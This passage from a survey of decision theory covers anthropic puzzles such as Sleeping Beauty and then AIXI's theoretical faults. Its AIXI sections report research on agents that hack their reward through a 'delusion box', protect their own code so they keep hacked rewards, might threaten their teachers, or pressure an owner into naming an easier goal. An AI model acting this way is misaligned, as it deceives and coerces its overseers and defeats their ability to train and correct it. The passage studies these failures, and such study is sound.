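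| | Digit is 1 | Digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in green rooms | 18 | 2 |
| Copies in red rooms | 2 | 18 |
| Total if the green-room copies accept | +$12 | −$52 |

Before you are copied, a policy of accepting has an expected value of ½ × $12 − ½ × $52 = −$20, so you want your copies to refuse. Then you wake up in a green room. Eighteen of the twenty copies see green if the digit is 1 and two do if it is 0, so you update to 90% confidence that it is 1. Accepting now seems to be worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent that updates on such evidence would, if it could rewrite itself, make itself stop updating this way.

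The conflict arises even for an agent that has no feelings about its copies. If accepting the bet creates one paperclip when the digit is 1 and destroys three when it is 0, an agent that wants only paperclips values the bet at −1 paperclips beforehand and at +0.6 in a green room.

The problem doesn't depend on copying either, as a reader soon pointed out. Twenty strangers could each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red marbles or the reverse, and those who draw green could decide for everyone. Someone who draws green should surely be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green, so the 90% is probably not the mistake. The trouble is that the people with green marbles make one joint decision, whether there are eighteen of them or two. Nine out of ten people who draw green do so from a mostly green bucket, but the group has a mostly green bucket only half the time.

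Bostrom suggested that each agent should count only its share of the responsibility. In the dollar version, a copy would count 1/18 of the gain and 1/2 of the loss. Its expected value is then 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2, so it refuses, which matches the earlier verdict. Yudkowsky nevertheless disliked this fix.

UDT needs no modification, because the agent keeps its prior of one half instead of updating to 90%. The agent compares "accept in a green room", which has an expected value of −$20, with "refuse in a green room", which has an expected value of $0, and refuses.

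Yudkowsky also worried that an agent that doesn't update could not rule out being a *Boltzmann brain*, a brain that forms by chance out of scattered particles, complete with false memories, and soon falls apart. Supporters of UDT answered that the same program runs in Boltzmann brains and ordinary ones, and that its choices have lasting effects almost only where it has a real body. The agent would therefore act sensibly, though without ever believing that it isn't a Boltzmann brain.

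### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong tried to build a theory of choice that uses no credences about which copy one is. He first circulated anthropic decision theory (ADT) in 2011 and regards it as UDT applied to anthropic problems. It relies on three principles:

1. An agent can commit itself to a later decision, unless its later self will have forgotten the commitment or will want something different.
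2. The history of a problem is irrelevant. Identical agents with the same options, consequences and probabilities should choose alike, however they got there.
3. What happens inside the problem matters only through the combinations of choices that are possible and what each combination is worth to each agent.

He tested them on Beauty. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she knows that she will buy once after heads and twice after tails. If she wants the most money in total, a coupon at price x is worth

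½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x

so she should commit to buying below 67p, as if tails had a probability of 2/3. If she cares instead about the average gain per awakening, the value is ½(1 − x) − ½x, and she should buy only below 50p. A total altruist therefore bets like a thirder and an average altruist like a halfer, though they agree about the coin.

Selfish agents were harder to analyse. Suppose tails creates both Beauty and Snow White, who are exactly alike, and heads creates just one of them, chosen at random. Armstrong distinguished two ways for Beauty to be selfish. A *physically* selfish Beauty is indifferent to a world in which only Snow White exists, so the coupon is worth −x with probability 1/4, nothing with probability 1/4, and 1 − x with probability 1/2. She therefore buys at any price below 67p. A *psychologically* selfish Beauty identifies with whoever exists after heads,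 and buys at any price below 50p.

The average altruist's price also depends on how many other people she cares about. With one outsider in the average, it rises to 57p, and with a hundred it is above 66p. Armstrong compared this to the reference class problem in SSA, with the agent choosing whose welfare to average instead of which observers to count.

He applied the theory to the Doomsday argument by offering an average altruist a choice of two coupons. One pays £1 if an event X happens, which would ensure humanity's survival. The other pays £1 if an unrelated event Y happens. Suppose X and Y each have a probability of one half, and the total population will be 200 trillion if humanity survives and 200 billion if it doesn't. A pound raises the average a thousand times more in the smaller population. The X coupon pays only when the population is large, while the Y coupon pays half the time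 in either case, so the altruist values the Y coupon about 500 times as highly. The altruist gives X and Y the same probability, though someone watching might infer that the altruist expects doom. A total altruist would be indifferent between the coupons.

Similar reasoning applies to the presumptuous philosopher. If the small universe contains one philosopher and the large one contains a trillion trillion, a total altruist should accept the philosopher's extreme odds, because every copy makes the same bet and the winnings add up. Armstrong wrote that a selfish philosopher would bet at even odds. By his own definitions, this is true only if the philosopher is psychologically selfish, since a physically selfish one would bet like a follower of SIA.

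For agents that are not identical, Armstrong defined a *self-confirming linking* as a restriction on two agents' joint choices that comes true if both believe it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suitable agents who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they believe they will choose differently, both defect and the belief turns out false. An agent following ADT accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. There may be several such linkings that favour different agents, and Armstrong left open how the agents should bargain over which to adopt.

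### When beliefs and choices cancel out

Different combinations of the older theories also produce Armstrong's thirder-like and halfer-like prices. The next table shows the most Beauty will pay for the same coupon if she wants the most money in total. An EDT agent takes buying now as evidence that she buys on the other day too, so she counts her winnings or losses twice after tails. A CDT agent counts only the coupon she is being offered.

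| | SSA (tails 1/2) | SIA (tails 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 50p | 67p |
| EDT | 67p | 80p |

EDT with SSA and CDT with SIA lead to the same bets because each doubles the weight of tails once. EDT doubles the money at stake on tails, and SIA doubles the odds of tails. EDT with SIA doubles both, which is the same mistake as in the absent-minded driver problem, so Beauty bets as if heads had a probability of 1/5.

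The philosopher R. A. Briggs proved in 2010 that the two matching pairs are both safe from *Dutch books*, sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Both mismatched pairs are vulnerable. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) recounts Christopher Hitchcock's example for CDT with SSA. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a ticket that returns 30 on tails. At each awakening, she pays 10 for a ticket that returns 20 on heads. Every ticket seems fair to her, but she loses 5 however the coin lands.

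Briggs's example for EDT with SIA works similarly. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each awakening she accepts another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. (Adding a few cents to each bet makes her strictly prefer to take it.) She loses about $5 either way.

Conitzer found that the matching pairs stop agreeing when Beauty's awakenings are alike but distinguishable. In his example, she wakes on both days, and a fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday she can pay 20 for a ticket that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's.

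Both kinds of agent buy the Sunday ticket. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders should agree that Tuesday is the opposite colour with probability 2/3, since three equally likely sequences include a white room and two of those also include a black one. A CDT agent expects 22 from a ticket that costs 24, and refuses. An EDT agent reasons that she would do the same in a black room, so she gains 9 twice if there is one:

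2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4

She buys, and loses 2 overall however the coins land. Calculated in advance, the average loss from always buying these tickets is 3. Seeing white rules out the case in which she wakes in a black room and a grey one and loses 24, so she leaves that case out of her calculation. But she still counts what she wins in black rooms because she always buys.

Under EDT, Beauty is exposed to this loss whatever her credences, as long as she takes her choice in a white room as evidence of what she would do in a black one. Conitzer argued that refusing to do so would be like seeing Kim be kind to a person on her left and learning nothing about how Kim treats people on her right.

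CDT with SIA avoids these losses, but it isn't always best. Conitzer (2015) proved in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that it earns the most on average in *additive* games, where each choice adds its own amount to the total and doesn't affect later awakenings. In other games it can earn less than another policy would, even when nobody disputes the credences. Suppose Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she assumes that her other two choices match each other, pressing Right now gains her $100 whether those choices are both Left or both Right. A CDT agent therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have earned her $200.

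A single refusal cancels the green-room bet, so the bet isn't additive. A CDT copy with 90% credence will accept if it expects the others to accept, so CDT with SIA doesn't guarantee the right answer there.

Conitzer then added a coin toss that, 1% of the time, replaces this game with one that rewards pressing Left. A Beauty who wrongly believes the replacement happens 99% of the time presses Left and earns more than one who has the odds right. He concluded that high earnings are weak evidence of correct credences.

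These results leave people free to choose beliefs that suit their decision rule. *Anthropics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, openly starts from a preference for EDT-like rules and so favours SSA with the narrowest reference class, which contains only observers with exactly the same experience. It adds that with a wider class, no standard decision theory reliably gives the choices that would have been best in advance.

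*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a post from 2024, rejects that way of choosing beliefs. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, then under EDT with SIA she should commit to taking only one of Briggs's bets. If she can't, each later bet is good by her beliefs at the time, and she can no longer choose the combination. The post also calls it odd that her beliefs about the world should depend on whether she follows CDT or EDT, or on whether she cares about her copies. That complaint is reasonable, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a rational agent should never wish in advance that it would later act differently.

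### Weighting observers by description length

Dai had started by looking for better credences. On the everything-list in the late 1990s, he proposed that some observers should count for more than others. This became known as UDASSA, from "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". The *universal distribution* gives each possible string of data a weight that depends on the computer programs that would output it. Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution, so short programs count most.

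The universal distribution can be applied to observers by treating your present experience as the data. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, thought the shortest program for that experience would have two parts, one that runs a whole universe and one that finds you inside it. If so, you should expect to be in a simple universe, in a place that is easy to specify. In Sleeping Beauty, the three possible awakenings would presumably need programs of about the same length, so they would get about equal weight. This gives the thirder's answer, a probability of 1/3 for heads. The method can also handle infinitely many observers, because their weights can shrink fast enough to add up to 1.

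Finney found the idea very attractive but listed several problems. No computer can calculate the weights exactly. They also depend on the programming language, so one language might make heads more likely and another tails. He credited two other objections to Dai. The idea gives zero probability to a device that solves the halting problem, which no ordinary computer can do, and it seems rash to be certain that no such device exists. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe splits into so many branches that finding one observer would take an enormous program, so observers in such a universe would get almost no weight.

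Dai later rejected UDASSA. UDT made it unnecessary to give each observer a probability, though for a time Dai still considered using description length to measure how much each individual should matter.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined UDASSA at length in 2021 and was sceptical that it helps with anthropic questions. In one of his examples, a million identical people wake in numbered rooms, and the program finds each person by room number, written in binary. On the machine he used, each extra digit divides the weight by three, so the person in room 1 gets 27 times the weight of the person in room 10 (1010 in binary).

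Carlsmith then imagined waking once in room 1 and once in room 2, each time caring only about the present awakening. UDASSA makes room 1 three times as likely as room 2, so under UDASSA he should accept a bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2. The bet has an expected gain of $5, but taking it at both awakenings loses $40 in total. Carlsmith saw no reason why the person in room 2 should expect to be in room 1.

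Real programs would probably not use door numbers, but nobody knows what they would use. A program that picked at random from all the observers in a universe would give results closer to SSA's. Carlsmith therefore thought people who applied UDASSA to actual problems were mostly guessing, but he granted that some unequal weighting may be unavoidable if there are infinitely many observers.

### Are the probabilities really preferences?

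If credences and values can substitute for each other this easily, perhaps there is no separate fact about what Beauty should believe. *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions* makes the strong claim that SIA and SSA probabilities don't exist until one specifies some preferences.

The claim fits how people score predictions. Suppose Beauty states a probability q for heads each time she wakes and receives a penalty equal to the square of her error. If she adds the penalties over awakenings, her expected penalty is ½(1 − q)² + ½ × 2q², which is lowest at q = 1/3. If she averages the penalties within each run of the experiment, her expected penalty is lowest at q = 1/2. Asking her to be as accurate as possible doesn't settle whether she should add or average them.

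Dai argued in 2009 that UDT turns questions about anthropic reasoning into ethical questions. In Dai's version of the presumptuous philosopher, the physicists can pay a dollar for the experiment or skip it and assume that the larger universe is real. If they assume this and are wrong, a power plant built on the false theory will explode and kill someone. The larger universe contains a trillion times as many people making this choice, so a policy of skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. Whether many small savings can outweigh a death is a moral question, and an agent following UDT can answer it without deciding which universe is more likely.

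One critic on LessWrong thought that this avoided the problem. The critic argued that a person who is copied in many experiments will remember a certain proportion of outcomes, and that it seems there should be a fact about what proportion to expect. Dai answered that an outside observer can list which copies will remember which proportions, and that there is nothing more to know. Dai also described a case in which remembered proportions are a bad guide. In each round, an experimenter makes two copies of a person labelled A, and all three guess whether they are A. Those who guess correctly get cake, and then only A goes on to the next round. The person left at the end remembers being A every time, but guessing "not A" wins cake for twice as many people as guessing "A". The critic replied that deleting people distorts the record, and that a third of all those who learn their label learn that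 they are A.

Carlsmith similarly objected that someone who asks whether the universe contains a vast number of copies of them seems to be asking what is true, not how much they care about copies. He also thought that beliefs can be separated from bets. An EDT agent can believe that heads has a probability of 1/2, demand better odds because a copy will make the same bet, and still expect to see heads half the time on leaving the room.

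The bets alone can't show that he is wrong. Expected utility multiplies a probability by a value, so one can always move a factor of two from one to the other. This is true even of the chance of rain, which people don't take to be a preference. Armstrong's argument also requires that the usual ways of fixing a probability, such as long-run frequencies and Dutch books, can't settle whether SSA or SIA is right. That is well supported for Sleeping Beauty, but there might be other grounds for a credence.

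The same freedom to move factors around also weakens some arguments for UDT. An agent that places no value on worlds where the coin landed the other way can follow UDT and still refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging. In a discussion of *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics*, the theory's proposer accepted that an argument for paying has to address this possibility, but had not yet addressed it.

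Selfish preferences are the hardest case. *Outlawing anthropics dissolving the dilemma* recommends imagining that the copies in the green-room bet have numbers tattooed on them, so that one can state what an agent wants without the word "I". One copy might care only about number 7 and know that it is number 7. Before it sees its room, the bet costs it $1 on average, because it is as likely to end up in a red room as in a green one. Once it sees a green room, accepting gains it $1 whatever the digit is. UDT recommends refusing if the copy cares about number 7 in every possible outcome, and accepting if it cares only about the person now standing in the green room. UDT doesn't determine which of these two preferences counts as selfish.

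Conitzer suggested a still simpler test, in which Beauty gets her reward in chocolate at once and cares only about the next few moments. What happens at other awakenings doesn't matter to her, so the price she will pay for a coupon on tails should match her credence in tails. Armstrong's theory can give her a price of either 1/2 or 2/3, depending on which kind of selfishness she has. In the version where the coin creates people, she would have to decide whether someone exactly like her, created in her place after heads, would have been her, and that is not much easier than deciding how likely tails is.

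## AIXI and the faults found in an ideal agent

The universal distribution, which Dai used to give observers different weights, began as a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined it with expected utility in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent he defined, now called AIXI, starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. No computer can run AIXI, but its definition fits on one line, so theorists could work out how it would behave. Over the next fifteen years they found serious faults in it.

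### Building the agent

Solomonoff's prior treats each possible explanation of the data as a computer program, written as a string of bits. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Suppose only two programs reproduce everything you have seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so after rescaling them to add up to 1, the shorter program has a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%. New data eliminate any program that would have output something else. A program keeps some weight as long as it fits the data, however long it is.

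An agent needs programs that respond to what it does. In Hutter's model, the agent and its environment take turns in cycles numbered from 1 to m, where m is the length of the agent's life. In cycle k the agent performs an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number. The reward might be 1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing, and 0 the rest of the time. The environment is an unknown program q, which a universal computer U runs on the agent's actions. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the agent's choice in cycle k like this, where the brackets after "max" and "Σ" show what each ranges over:

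aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^−ℓ(q)

It is easiest to read from the right:

1. The last sum takes one complete possible life, with all its actions, observations and rewards. It adds up the weights of every program that would return exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions. Programs that get the past wrong drop out, which is how AIXI learns.
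2. The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the end of that life.
3. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return in one cycle, and each "max" picks the best action for that cycle. They alternate because the agent will see each response before it acts again.
4. The "arg max" at the front returns the action that begins the best plan.

Suppose only the 10-bit and 12-bit programs are left, and AIXI can pull one of two levers in each cycle. The left lever always gives a reward of 1 under both programs. The right lever always gives 0 under the shorter program and 3 under the longer one, which has probability 0.2. In its last cycle AIXI pulls the left lever, because the right lever's expected reward is only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. With ten cycles left, one pull of the right lever would show which program is true, and AIXI could then use the better lever for the other nine cycles.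 That plan has an expected reward of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2, compared with 10 for always pulling left, so AIXI tries the right lever without needing a separate rule about when to explore.

### A definition to test ideas on

Hutter thought AI had made little progress because nobody agreed on what intelligence was. He offered AIXI as a "gold standard" that practical programs could approximate. One approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules.

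People worried about advanced AI also used AIXI as a stand-in for machines that did not yet exist. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* argues that safety analysis is "hand-waving" until someone replaces the vague idea of future AI with a well-defined algorithm. Hutter imagined putting AIXI in a humanoid robot and releasing it into society, and he listed questions to study before anyone took that risk. He expected AIXI to want to improve itself, and probably to kill itself if its teachers had led it to believe in a heaven of maximum reward. He thought it might also threaten its teachers to get more reward.

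Hutter had called AIXI optimal partly because no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, this is true of every agent, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

They also showed how much AIXI depends on the programming language, which determines how long each program is. A badly chosen language does limited harm in pure prediction, because data keep arriving and eventually outweigh it. But an agent gets data only about what it tries. If the language in the lever example made the second program seven bits longer than the first instead of two, that program's probability would be below 1%, and trying the right lever would be worth only about 9.2 over ten cycles. AIXI would therefore pull the left lever every time and never find out whether it was wrong.

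Leike and Hutter constructed far worse languages, in which AIXI is convinced that breaking some arbitrary rule will permanently end its rewards. It then obeys the rule as long as it expects at least a little reward from doing so. AIXI is therefore ideal only relative to a choice of language, and their result does not identify a good one.

### Agents that falsify their inputs

AIXI's owners would presumably use rewards to train it to do what they want. But its formula refers only to the reward it receives, whatever caused it. According to the LessWrong article *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Such behavior is called *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

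Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the problem a formal setting. They placed a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and part of each action is a program that tells the box how to change the observations. At first the box leaves them as they are. Ring and Orseau then asked which of four agents, all modelled on AIXI, would use it once they had learned that it was there:

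| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its input | Yes, to set the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observing that its goal is achieved, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next input correctly | Yes, to produce an input that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently, because its own output tells it nothing about the world |

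They calculated how sure a reinforcement-learning agent, the type AIXI is, has to be that the box exists before it will use it. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let P be the agent's credence that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it could earn without using the box if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. So the agent will use the box once P is above 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, any credence above two-thirds is enough.

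This agent can leave the rest of its observations alone and still see the world accurately, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see and so lose that ability.

Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by storing their code in the environment, where something might change it. They compared the reinforcement-learning agent with a *survival agent*, which values only keeping its original code. In a simplified case, where the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always gets zero reward, the best behaviour is the same for both. The box already gives the reinforcement-learning agent the maximum reward, so it only has to keep its code intact. An agent that protects itself well enough can hack its rewards without losing future ones. Hutter had thought AIXI would probably not hack its rewards, since an agent that did so might die and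 lose its future rewards, but he referred readers to this result.

Ring and Orseau presented most of this as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its true environment, although they expected that a version still learning its environment would behave similarly. They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general AI. That is a strange recommendation for safety, because an agent that wants only knowledge has no more reason to do what people want than one that wants only reward.

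### Goals about the world

An alternative is to give the agent a goal about the world instead of its inputs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends calculating utility from the agent's model of its environment. An agent that wants a room to be warm can then foresee that faking the thermometer reading won't warm the room. This approach works only if the model is accurate, but the paper argues that an inaccurate model would cause much simpler disasters, such as an agent mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself in the head.

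A good learner will also replace its model from time to time, and a goal defined in terms of the old model may be undefined in the new one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an *ontological crisis*. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. Suppose programmers describe the warm room by how its atoms move, and the agent then learns quantum physics. Its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so nothing in it matches the goal.

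De Blanc proposed to translate the goal by finding a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The value of a new state is the average old value of the states it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s → t) × U_old(t)

Here φ(s → t) is the probability that the map assigns to the old state t. To choose φ, you look for a second map in the opposite direction and adjust both maps until each model, using them, predicts the other's next state and sensory readings as closely as possible.

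He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Then it learns that there are five squares. A simple search for the best maps got stuck on several different solutions, but the best result in ten runs matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one. The middle square of the five matched each of the old middle squares with a probability of about one half. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

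The answer is less obvious for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would give a value of 1 to the fourth of the five squares and about 0.5 to the middle one. That is a reasonable compromise, but it comes only from the structure of the two models, so it doesn't reflect any reason the programmers may have had for choosing the third square. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. He presented it to get others interested in the problem.

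Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, accepted that programmers might not be able to write down the right goal at all. His *value learner* has a list of possible utility functions and assigns each a probability based on evidence. It rates an action a by this sum:

V(a) = Σ P(future | past, a) × Σ P(U | future) × U(future)

The first sum is over possible futures, as in AIXI, but a second sum, over utility functions, replaces the reward. Dewey showed that such an agent can learn and pursue any utility function on its list, as long as the programmers specify what counts as evidence about which one is right. They don't have to specify the goal itself, but a mistake in specifying the evidence may be just as bad.

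Suppose a value learner thinks two goals are equally likely to be correct and plans to ask its owner which one is. It can score 10 on the easy goal and 2 on the hard one. If it asks neutrally, its expected score is ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. If it can pressure the owner into naming the easy goal, and its rules count that answer as genuine evidence, its expected score is 10. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied agents that have an incentive to manipulate what they learn about values. He found a complete solution for agents that use probabilities over utility functions, but it may be too restrictive, and nobody yet knew of a general agent with the features the solution requires.

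### Vast rewards at tiny probabilities

AIXI's lifetime and rewards are finite, so the total reward it can expect is limited. A goal such as saving lives may have no such limit. Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging* described how an unlimited goal could ruin an agent that uses Solomonoff's prior. In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an enormous number of people if refused.

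Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, gave a version with numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers the philosopher Pascal a deal. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is

1,000 quadrillion × 1/10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days

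so Pascal hands over the wallet. He might reply that bigger promises are less believable, which is sensible, but Solomonoff's prior doesn't reduce the probability fast enough. Yudkowsky used a notation in which 3↑↑3 is 3 raised to the power 3³, about 7.6 trillion. Adding one more arrow gives 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes. If an extra arrow makes the program describing the threat ten bits longer, its weight falls by a factor of only 1,024.

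The chance that paying kills people would cancel the chance that it saves them only if the two were exactly equal, because with numbers this large the slightest difference in probability outweighs everything else. Yudkowsky also considered giving less weight to programs that need a lot of time or memory. An agent that did this might conclude that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop would take far less memory to compute than real galaxies. He had no solution that satisfied him.

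De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that the difficulty goes deeper than a single mugger. His agent assigns some probability to every computable environment, at least as large as a minimum that a program can calculate from the environment's description. Its utility depends on the sequence of things it perceives, and some program can find sequences with utility as high as you like. The proof goes roughly as follows:

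1. Take the first n programs in some fixed list. Run each on the input 0, ignore those that never stop, and call the largest number that any of the others outputs B(n). However fast a computable function grows, B exceeds it infinitely often.
2. Turn each of these programs into an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far, then shows it a sequence worth at least as much as the program's output.
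3. The probability of such an environment cannot shrink faster than some computable function, because of the minimum. So infinitely often the utility, which is at least B(n), is larger than 1 divided by the probability.
4. Probability times utility is then at least 1 for infinitely many environments, and the sum never settles on a finite value.

If the agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If its utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. The agent cannot compare any two policies, so it can't even conclude that it ought to pay the mugger. The earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) showed for a similar set-up that a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities only if it has both an upper and a lower limit.

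De Blanc listed four ways to avoid this problem. One could exclude some computable environments, use a utility function that no program can calculate, or make utility depend on something other than perceptions. In the last case the theorem doesn't apply, but the sum might still fail to converge. He thought the remaining option, putting a limit on utility, was the simplest.

Each repair creates a new problem. *Pascal's Muggle*, a later post, considers an agent that gives extremely low probabilities to any claim of enormous effects. Even if a stranger making such a claim snaps his fingers and a giant figure appears in the sky, the agent won't believe him, because no realistic amount of evidence would be enough. Limiting utility means that, near the limit, further gains add almost no utility. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, proved that every theory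 for ranking gambles has at least one of three defects. It may be *reckless*, and rank a minute chance of a big enough gain above any sure gain. It may be *timid*, as theories with limited utility are, and rank avoiding a tiny extra risk above arbitrarily large gains. If it is neither, it must allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaced AIXI's reward with a general utility function. It required this function to be *continuous* to ensure that a best policy exists. Roughly, this means that events far enough in the future make arbitrarily little difference to utility. Without this condition, an agent might get more utility the longer it waits to press a button, as long as it eventually presses it. Waiting one more step would then always be better, so no policy would be best.

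### An agent outside its world

In AIXI's formula, the actions come from outside the environment program, and nothing that happens in the environment can change how AIXI chooses them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without thinking that the game runs their mind. A real machine, however, is part of the world it acts on. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* says that an agent like AIXI might never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware.

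AIXI's list of possible worlds contains only computable environments. AIXI itself is not computable, so no program on the list contains an accurate copy of it, and adding one is difficult. If two such agents play a game against each other, neither agent's list includes the actual opponent, so their beliefs lack what game theorists call a *grain of truth*.

Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* includes this problem and the question of how something like AIXI could care about the external world. UDT partly addresses both, because its world programs contain the agent and its utility function covers the histories of those programs. However, it still depends on a "mathematical intuition" that Dai left unspecified.

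In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a more exact approach. They imagined programs that can toss coins and consult an *oracle*, a device that answers questions no ordinary program can. You can ask the oracle whether a program will output 1 with more than a certain probability, even if that program consults the same oracle. A program could try to contradict the oracle by asking whether it is itself more likely than not to output 1, and then doing the opposite of what the answer predicts. The oracle stays consistent by answering yes or no with equal probability, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The rules allow a random answer when the probability is exactly at the threshold. They called an oracle that answers consistently for all such programs a *reflective oracle*, and proved that one exists mathematically.

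An AIXI that considers all oracle-consulting environments can itself be an oracle-consulting program, so the environments it considers include worlds with agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this reflective version. Later work showed that a program can approximate a suitable oracle by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although nobody can tell when they have settled. As far as anyone has shown, this makes the reflective version easier to approximate than the original AIXI. But it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat the chance to improve itself.

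Self-AIXI, from 2023, is also uncertain about its own behaviour. AIXI plans its whole life in advance, whereas Self-AIXI predicts what it will do later and chooses only the best next action given that prediction. The original paper assumes that the ways of behaving the agent thinks it might follow include an optimal one, and leaves open which beliefs would guarantee this. Reflective oracles provide suitable beliefs. Self-AIXI also assumes that its own program and the environment's are independent, so it learns nothing from its choices about other agents that may be built like it.

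Wyeth and Hutter examined what happens without that assumption. Their *joint AIXI* applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole record of actions and inputs, as if one program had produced both. The agent's own actions then count as evidence about which program it is in, much as under EDT. Researchers had generally taken for granted that this simple idea fails, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

They tested it on an environment that just repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next input will match, though a person would see the pattern at once. The cause is partly technical, in that Solomonoff's prior leaves some probability unassigned because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling the probabilities of each next symbol so that they add to 1 lets the agent learn to predict every deterministic environment,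 whatever actions it takes. It is an open question whether something similar holds for environments that involve chance. The failure is also less damaging than it sounds, because the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and the agent might never choose such a sequence itself.

In November 2025, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, went further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They described agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. Using reflective oracles, they built a version whose hypotheses cover every computable universe and still include the true one, so several such agents can predict one another consistently.

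A universe with two similar agents takes a shorter program to describe than one with two unrelated agents. The team proved that an agent starting from a Solomonoff prior therefore always treats its own behaviour as some evidence about its environment. Like an EDT agent, it cooperates with an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, without needing to see the copy's code. But anyone who rejects EDT will doubt that such an agent is an ideal to aim for.

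Meulemans and colleagues also proved that such agents come close to an equilibrium in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs, provided those beliefs include the truth. This is a weaker guarantee than each agent doing what is best given how similar the agents really are, which the team defined as a separate equilibrium. The framework also does not solve the older problem about goals, because these agents still learn from reward, and understanding that they are part of the world gives them no reason to avoid using a delusion box.

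## Whether a program can trust its rewritten self

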